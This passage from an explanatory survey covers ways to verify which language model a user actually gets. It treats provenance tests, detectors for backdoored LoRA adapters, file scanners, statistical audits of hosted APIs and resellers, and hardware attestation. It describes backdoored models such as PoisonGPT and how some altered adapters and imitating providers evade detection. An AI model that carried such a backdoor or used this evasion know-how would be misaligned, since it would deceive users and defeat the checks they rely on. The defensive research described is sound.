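Some tests need less access or give firmer guarantees. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared only outputs. They gave two models the same random prompts and checked whether both chose the same next token more often than unrelated models would. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the related pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were related. They assumed that nobody had tried to evade the test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test on weights that gives an exact probability of a false match if certain assumptions about the models'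 design and training hold. A second version doesn't give an exact probability, but it works on disguised models and can identify which parts of two models are related.

Heavy fine-tuning makes some tests less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two existing weight-based measures fell clearly for some fine-tuned models, while its own measure stayed close to 1 for all of them.

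An ancestry test is good at catching a completely different model under a familiar name, but it is much less useful against tampering, because a backdoored copy is a true descendant of the original. *PoisonGPT*, for example, should pass as a descendant of GPT-J-6B. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.9998 against its parent, so the tool identified the right parent but labelled the model a quantized copy. They warn that at 4 bits or fewer, the tool cannot distinguish a quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. A small malicious change could also look like quantization. The tool reads at most about 2% of a 15-gigabyte model, so it could miss a change confined to a few weights.

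### Adapters with no original

Many adapters have no original to compare with, because the version on the download page is the only one. The user may trust the base model but know nothing about the adapter's maker. Researchers have therefore tried to detect backdoors from the adapter alone, by examining its weights or testing its behaviour.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) calculates 20 numbers from an adapter's changes to one layer. Most of them describe the size of the changes and whether they are concentrated in a few directions. A simple statistical model, fitted to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, turns these numbers into a score. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong et al., 2024) instead trains a neural network to distinguish clean from backdoored adapters directly from their weights. The paper introduces a collection of 13,300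 clean and backdoored adapters and keeps a fifth of it for testing.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested the behaviour of adapters meant to recognise messages that try to manipulate an AI system. Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of such messages and counted how often each adapter called them harmless. One phrase with an unusually strong effect, or many phrases with some effect, suggests a backdoor.

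| Detector | Adapters in the test | Result on familiar attacks | False alarms | Result on unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 150 clean, 150 backdoored | Caught 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | A fifth of 13,300 | 98–100% accuracy | Counted within accuracy | 50–95% accuracy after training on one attack, 90–95% after training on three |
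| Lelle | 4 clean, 30 backdoored | Caught 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | Caught 25 or 26 of 30 |

Sun and colleagues' detector had almost perfect results on the kinds of attack it was trained on, but a user can't know which kind to expect. When they trained it on one kind of attack and tested it on another, it was right only 50–64% of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations. Guessing would be right half the time if half of the adapters were clean. Training on three kinds of attack helped considerably. The detector was no better than guessing on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA missing from its training data.

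In Lelle's test, "unfamiliar" means that none of the phrases resembled the trigger. The adapters that the test missed had unreliable backdoors. A second trigger was harder to detect because the backdoor responded to none of the other phrases in the set, and one of Lelle's two measures failed completely for that trigger.

The false-alarm figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each of three model families and tested each one on 50 clean adapters. No false alarms in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Lelle had only four clean adapters and set the alarm threshold so that none of them would exceed it, which guaranteed no false alarms. Sun and colleagues' detector was 93% accurate. If half of the adapters in the test were clean, it could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to 14% of the clean ones.

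When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more clean adapters than backdoored ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters have a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 500 clean adapters and 9 or 10 backdoored ones. An alert is a good reason to examine an adapter or choose another, but it isn't proof of tampering.

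The studies also disagree about how a backdoor changes an adapter's weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the changes in backdoored adapters were concentrated in fewer directions. Lelle found that similar measures did little better than guessing, but that the size of the changes varied more between the parts of a backdoored adapter than between those of a clean one. This variation separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the 4 clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, which may explain the disagreement. A weight-based detector therefore must be recalibrated for each base model on adapters known to be clean or backdoored. Lelle's behavioural test worked on the larger model without recalibration,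 though it was tested on few adapters.

An attacker who knows about a detector may be able to avoid it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test this, but Sun and colleagues found that some altered adapters evaded their detector every time. In one such case, the adapter kept nearly all its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but its backdoor worked only about 46% of the time. Sun and colleagues regard this as a considerable drawback for the attacker, though such a backdoor could still be useful to someone who can try repeatedly.

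A user who decides to run an unfamiliar adapter can also monitor it. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first records an adapter's internal activity on ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of its modules where this activity is steadiest. If a later prompt causes a sharp spike in those modules, the system rejects the prompt before the model answers. Across 75 adapters, it rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger, with an error rate on clean prompts that the paper describes as small. The method assumes that the base model is trustworthy.

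No single defence is likely to be enough. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences under the same conditions and found that those designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

### File scanners

File scanners look for known kinds of danger and need no original for comparison. Antivirus programs search for code that resembles known malware. Pickle scanners read a file without running it, list the functions it would call when loaded, and flag any that could start other programs or contact the internet. Other scanners look for Python files in the repository, suspicious instructions in chat templates, or extra data after the weights.

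The result depends on which of these a scanner covers. For example, antivirus programs and pickle scanners missed the Mir2k models, but Düzgün's template scan found them. It is therefore worth using several kinds of scanner and rescanning a file whenever it changes.

A clean scan is not evidence of origin, because a substitute need not contain anything a scanner would recognise. If someone uploads a small model under the name of a better one, all its files can be harmless. Altered weights, such as those in *PoisonGPT*, are also only numbers, which give a scanner nothing to recognise. An alert does not prove substitution either, since a genuine older model may trigger one if its publisher saved it as a pickle file with unusual functions.

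## Checking a hosted model that the user never downloads

Many people use a model through an API, which lets their program send text to a company's servers and receive an answer. Each request includes a model's name, but the company decides which model answers and can change it from one request to the next. The user has no file to hash, signature to check or chat template to read.

A provider can also substitute another model easily, because many services use the same request format. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Eleven of them ran on open-source software that lets users call models from different companies in the same format.

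The wrong model can also answer by accident. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, whose server ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running. A user who asked for a different model would have received ordinary-looking answers from the running one.

### What the tests compare

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways, a tester has to compare many answers instead of looking for an exact match.

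Cai and colleagues state the claim that a provider is honest as a hypothesis:

P_service(y | x) = P_reference(y | x) for every prompt x

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The reference is a trusted copy of the model. For an open model, it usually runs on the tester's own computer, while for a closed model it has to be the developer's official service. The tester collects answers from the hosted model and the reference, and rejects the hypothesis that their probabilities are the same if chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the answers.

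A rejection means that the two differ, but the cause may be innocent. A common one is temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A model that picks between two tokens 60% and 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 picks them 69% and 31% of the time at 0.5. Providers also add hidden instructions or discourage the model from repeating itself, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) found that one model developer's own service applied a fairly strong penalty to words the model had already used.

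Rounding causes smaller differences, such as those between Kübler and colleagues' repeated runs of the same model. Rounding can vary with the chip and with the number of customers' requests that a server processes together (the batch size). Once one token changes, every later token in that answer can change.

The tester also has to decide what counts as the same model. If a provider doesn't state its number format, customers may disagree about whether an 8-bit copy is what they paid for. TokenRhythm treated services with 8-bit weights as ordinary honest services but put those with 4-bit weights in a separate group.

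### Asking the model what it is

The simplest test is to ask the model its name, which requires no reference copy and costs almost nothing. Cai and colleagues asked four open models and their 8-bit copies such questions, 500 times each. The models usually gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. They answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. The test might therefore expose a Mistral model sold as Llama, but not a small Llama sold as a large one.

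A provider can also tell the model what to call itself. Cai and colleagues gave three models a hidden instruction to say they were Llama, and the test became much less accurate for all three. Some of the models still occasionally named their real developer.

Writing style is harder to control. A program trained on many answers can learn to recognise which model wrote a text. According to Cai and colleagues, in an earlier experiment this method told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same series with about 80%. But when they trained such programs on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, the programs could not distinguish 8-bit copies from the originals. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

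### Comparing two sets of answers

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, compares the two sets of answers directly. It needs only text from the service and from the reference. Cai and colleagues used a version that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

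Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two answers from the service, k is the number of matching positions, and E means the average over many pairs. Suppose two reference answers to a prompt match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 12 positions, MMD² is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the test finds no difference. If a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9, MMD² is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

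The tester then needs to know how large a distance chance alone could produce. In a permutation test, a program mixes the two sets of answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If both sets came from the same model, the real division is equivalent to a random one, so its distance should not be unusually large. If only 30 of the 1,000 random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.03, and a tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the hypothesis that both sets came from the same model.

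In the April 2025 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues reported that this test was poor at detecting quantization. They compared three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with quantized copies, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia in several languages. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the same as raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

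The test did better on two models with 70 billion parameters, as long as the 8-bit copy answered every request. But a provider can send only some requests to the copy and the rest to the original. When the copy answered 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, so a provider could save money on a fifth of its traffic with little risk of being caught by this test.

Honest services can also fail the test. Cai and colleagues found large distances between copies of the same model, even at the established provider Together.ai. A tester who compares a service with a single reference copy may therefore be measuring differences in the software that runs the model.

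### Ranking each answer

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, though the tester must have their own copy of the model. It has four steps:

1. The tester sends a prompt to the service once and to their own copy 100 times.
2. A program scores how unusual each of the 101 answers is for the reference model.
3. The tester records the share of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer.
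4. The tester repeats this for 100 prompts and checks whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The reference model ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. The program looks up the rank of each token in the answer and averages the logarithms of these ranks to get the score. An answer with the most likely token at every position scores 0, and less likely tokens raise the score.

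If the service runs the reference model, its answer is just another random draw, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 reference answers. About 10 of the 100 shares should then be above 0.9. If 30 of them are, the service's answers are too unusual. The Cramér–von Mises test turns the unevenness into a single number:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest share. If the shares were spread perfectly evenly, r(i) would equal (2i − 1)/(2n). Larger differences from these values give a larger ω².

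Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the MMD test, allowing each test 100 requests to the service. They varied the proportion of answers generated by a quantized copy from 0% to 100%. The table gives each test's average power across these proportions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
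| 4-bit Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 8-bit Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8-bit Gemma-2-9B | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral or Gemma, given that random alarms at a rate of 5% would have a power of 0.05. The rank test was much better at detecting larger changes. Its average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the model had a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules. It could also detect light fine-tuning on 500 examples.

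The rank test has an advantage against a provider that watches for tests, because its queries look like normal use. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations and sent each one once, while their version of the MMD test sent each prompt ten times. They did not try the rank test against a provider that knew how it worked.

The researchers also measured how the tests responded to differences not caused by substitution. When they moved the same three models from one type of Nvidia chip to another, the rank test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%. Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral-7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted all the text by one character, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

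### Log probabilities

Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. These are much more informative than the text alone. Suppose a service answers "Paris" and reports a probability of 92% for that token. The tester's own copy of the model should give almost the same number for the same text. If it gives 85%, and similar gaps appear throughout the answer, the service probably uses different weights or a different number format. An answer of 200 tokens provides 200 comparisons, so the tester needs few requests.

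In April 2025, Cai and colleagues considered log probabilities the stronger kind of evidence but noted that many users cannot get them. Four of the 11 services they surveyed that March, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, returned none, and some others returned only the value for the chosen token. A service that sends recognisable test questions to the genuine model will also return genuine log probabilities for them.

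Different chips and programs produce slightly different probabilities even when a service is honest, which limits this method too. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) describes Cai and colleagues' work as evidence that simple output comparisons fail under the harmless variation of production systems. The tester therefore has to measure how much several honest services differ before setting a limit on acceptable differences.

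### One-word answers

Bruckner's own test uses questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their most common answers differ from model to model. For a typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. These answers form a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in a model's outputs that can help to identify it.

The full test has ten tasks, including random letters, colours, cities and coin flips, each in four languages. Bruckner collected up to 30 answers to each question from 165 models, then measured the difference between models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

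JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the two models' answer patterns, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. The divergence is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. If one model answers a question with "7" 80% of the time and "4" 20% of the time, while another answers "7" 30% of the time and "4" 70% of the time, the divergence is about 0.19. The test averages the divergence over all the questions.

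The tester needs a trusted service for comparison but not the model's weights, so the method can check a closed model against its developer's official API. Collecting the data cost an average of $0.21 per model. With all 40 questions, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of different ones. With eight questions and about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%.

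These error rates may be too optimistic for checking a real reseller. For the genuine cases, Bruckner compared two halves of the same set of answers, so differences between providers had little effect. When he compared the same model at two providers, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the range he had found between different models. Some of those providers may have substituted a model, but the test may also be sensitive to legitimate differences in settings. He also excluded models that always reason before answering, because the test depends on the model's immediate choice.

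### Allowing for honest settings

TokenRhythm's test tries to distinguish legitimate changes in settings from model substitution. A different temperature or a hidden instruction makes all of a service's answers slightly more or less typical of the model. If a provider instead sends a tenth of the requests to another model, most answers stay the same and a few become very unusual for the original model.

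The tester sends 200 different prompts to the service and uses their own copy of the model to score each answer:

z = Σ(s − h) / √(Σσ²)

For each token, s is its surprise, h is the expected surprise of a token sampled from the model at that position, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. Suppose an answer has a total surprise of 52, and the expected total is 38 with a standard deviation of 4. The score is then (52 − 38) / 4 = 3.5.

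The program looks for the temperature that brings the average of the 200 scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. The program then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the tester runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and, for each combination, finds the count that is exceeded in only 5% of trials. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

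One audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. TokenRhythm tested the audit on 26 services presumed honest, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. That presumption was based on the services' documentation and a short test of their settings, without access to their servers.

To measure how reliably its test detects substitution, TokenRhythm mixed answers from genuine models with answers from six substitutes. With 10% of answers replaced, the test detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and at least 99% of the time in half of the settings. Under the same strict limit on false alarms, the company's adapted versions of the rank and MMD tests detected none of the mixtures in the main comparison. That comparison used short answers, and the company was testing its own method against others'.

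The test sometimes failed to detect a substitute at all. One substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, an older release sold as Qwen3.8-27B. With users' normal settings and 10% of answers replaced, the test detected the older model 69% of the time when its answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. Even with 25% of answers replaced, it detected the model from the developer's platform only 7% of the time. How a service runs the substitute can therefore affect detection as much as which model it uses.

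| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the service | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Zhu and colleagues' version) | Answers from a trusted copy | 100 | Average power 0.21–0.63 for 4-bit copies | 8–14% after a change of chip |
| Rank test | Their own copy of the model, for 10,000 answers | 100 | Average power 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies | 6–9% after a change of chip |
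| One-word answers, short version | A trusted service | About 120 | About 89% of different models | About 11% |
| TokenRhythm's test | Their own copy of the model | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers replaced | Up to 7% |

The detection figures are not directly comparable because each group chose its own models and substitutes. Detecting a completely different model is much easier than detecting a 4-bit copy of the right one.

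### Audits of real services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin provided the best-known early evidence that hosted models can behave differently from the originals. According to Bruckner, they tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's original weights. Quantization, settings and software faults can all change a model's answers, so this result doesn't prove that the 11 companies deliberately sold the wrong model.

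Zhang and colleagues audited shadow APIs between September and December 2025, using several kinds of evidence. They had found the 17 services through code for research papers, and 187 papers had used them. They tested eight models at each of three services. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends the model a set of special questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

For 11 of the 24 services (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on six services they had set up themselves, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. It wrongly flagged the correct services in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. At that 3% rate, testing 24 correct services would produce fewer than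 one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

However, the tool may have identified some replacements incorrectly. At two services, it matched the advertised GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. But their scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, and a model of that size should have done far worse. The matches may have been wrong, or the services may have used a better model for those questions. In four other cases, the closest match was larger or newer than the advertised model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. Saving on computing does not easily explain these matches.

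The evidence was stronger for one service's GPT-4o-mini, whose answers most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The MMD test also found that they differed from the official model's answers, and the service did badly on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-7B by itself:

| Benchmark | Official GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 44.61% | 42.93% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 14.44% | 3.33% |

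A customer who tested the service only on GPQA could easily have accepted the small model as genuine. AIME showed a larger gap, but it has only 30 problems, so the difference is about three problems per run. Because the tests agree, substitution is the most likely explanation, but they do not prove it, since the researchers could not see which model the server ran.

Gemini-2.5-flash showed the opposite pattern. LLMmap matched it to the right model at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at Google's official service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, an identity check alone would have missed the problem because the weights were the right ones.

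Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 combinations. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper.

An audit by the company BazaarLink, *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market*, found far fewer problems. It reports that 10 of 171 services (5.8%) showed any sign of substitution during 14 days and that 2 of 149 (1.3%) showed a persistent one. BazaarLink reported a substitution only when several kinds of evidence agreed, so its method would likely flag fewer services. It also made only 625 test runs, fewer than four per service, which could easily miss occasional substitution. The two audits covered different services with different methods, so neither gives a reliable estimate for the whole market.

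Repeating a test helps to rule out random false alarms. If a company runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 100 honest services, it should expect about five alarms. A second test with new prompts would clear most of those services if the alarms were due to chance. But a service with a constant harmless difference, such as the missing space in Hugging Face's answers, would fail every time, so a tester also has to look for the cause before accusing the provider.

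A service can also switch models after it passes a test. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and saving the raw answers so that others can examine them later.

Testing becomes harder still if the provider tries to pass the test. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a weaker model can imitate a stronger model's fingerprint. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also concludes that tests based only on outputs are often not robust against realistic substitution. For services that show users a summary of the model's reasoning, it proposes a check that uses that summary as evidence.

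### Remote attestation

Remote attestation provides evidence from the server itself. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine. This isolation is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs there. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* describes how the company applies this to language models, using protected Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips.

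The check works roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes the expected measurements, which are hashes of the software and weights that should be running.
2. As the server starts, its processor measures the operating system and the program or container image. The graphics chip measures its own software.
3. The user sends a new random number, so the provider cannot reuse an old report.
4. The processor and the graphics chip put their measurements into reports and sign them with keys built into the hardware.
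5. The user checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the expected values.
6. If everything matches, the user opens an encrypted connection to that protected environment and sends the prompt.

Suppose a provider promises the original version of an open model but loads a 4-bit copy. The measured hash of the weights would not match the expected one, and the user could stop before sending any data. Comparing hashes also catches the 8-bit copies that statistical tests tend to miss, and it needs no test questions.

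The check has to include the weights. If the measured program downloads its weights after starting, a report on the program alone doesn't verify them unless the program also checks their hash. The check also has to tie the report to the machine that answers the user's requests. Otherwise, a provider could show a valid report from one machine and answer requests from another, and a reseller between the user and the protected server could do the same.

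Customers can already buy such services, though vendors supply most of the information about them. Phala offers protected models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. In November 2026, Chutes' *Private inference* let customers filter the company's live catalogue for models that run in protected hardware, but a catalogue label is only the provider's statement. Chutes warns customers not to treat a report as proof merely because their program can read it. They must also check its signature.

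Protected hardware adds some overhead, and researchers disagree about whether it is practical for large models. Cai and colleagues say it adds much less overhead than a mathematical proof but requires particular equipment. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to run the largest models entirely inside TEEs, because these have limited memory and slow the computation. Phala's service suggests that newer graphics chips have eased this problem for at least some models.

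Some systems reduce the overhead by protecting only the most sensitive parts of a model and running the heavy calculations on an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes weaknesses in one such design. A user who sees "TEE" should therefore find out which calculations the hardware protects.

Attestation also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. The provider has the machine in its own building and may have months to attack it. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false reports that would pass the user's check. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on TEEs exist but leave them out of their analysis.

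### Mathematical proofs and spot checks

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method could work for closed models.

The main obstacle is the time needed to create the proof. According to Jin and colleagues, leading systems take thousands of times as long as the ordinary calculation, and one added up to 15 minutes per token with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take about 50 hours. Proofs may be useful for an occasional high-value decision by a small model, but they are far too slow for a chatbot.

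Jin and colleagues propose a less computationally intensive method called auditable inference, in which the user checks only a random sample of the work. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware but divides its layers into blocks, saves the numbers that pass between blocks, and immediately sends their hashes to the user. Later, the user picks a block, and a TEE on the provider's side recalculates it from the saved numbers and the committed weights. The TEE confirms that the saved numbers match their hashes and that the new result agrees with the recorded one, allowing for small rounding differences.

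The provider sends the hashes before it knows which block the user will choose, so it cannot correct only that block afterwards. If it uses a cheaper model for 10% of answers, a user who checks one random block in each of 30 random answers has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of checking at least one answer from the cheaper model. Almost any block from a different model should fail the recalculation. A provider that altered only one block in each answer would be harder to catch, since the user would have to pick that block.

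| Method | What the user has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation of the whole service | The chip maker and the security of the hardware | Every request runs on protected hardware |
| Auditable inference | The same, but only for the blocks checked | Storage and hashing for every request, protected hardware only for checks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | Up to 15 minutes per token in one system |

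Jin and colleagues report that their method adds only modest overhead. It uses ordinary processors with TEEs, which are more widely available than protected graphics chips, and the TEE has to hold only one block at a time. But the provider has to store many intermediate numbers and cooperate when the user asks for a check. The method finds a substitution only after the user has received the answer, whereas attestation can reveal one before the user sends the prompt.

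All three methods link an answer to particular weights, but the user still has to know whether those weights belong to the named model. For an open model, the user can compare the hash of the weights with one that the developer has signed. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without releasing the weights, which would let a reseller's customers check that they were getting that model. If the developer runs the service itself, the hash lets customers detect later changes, but they must trust the developer about what the first version was.
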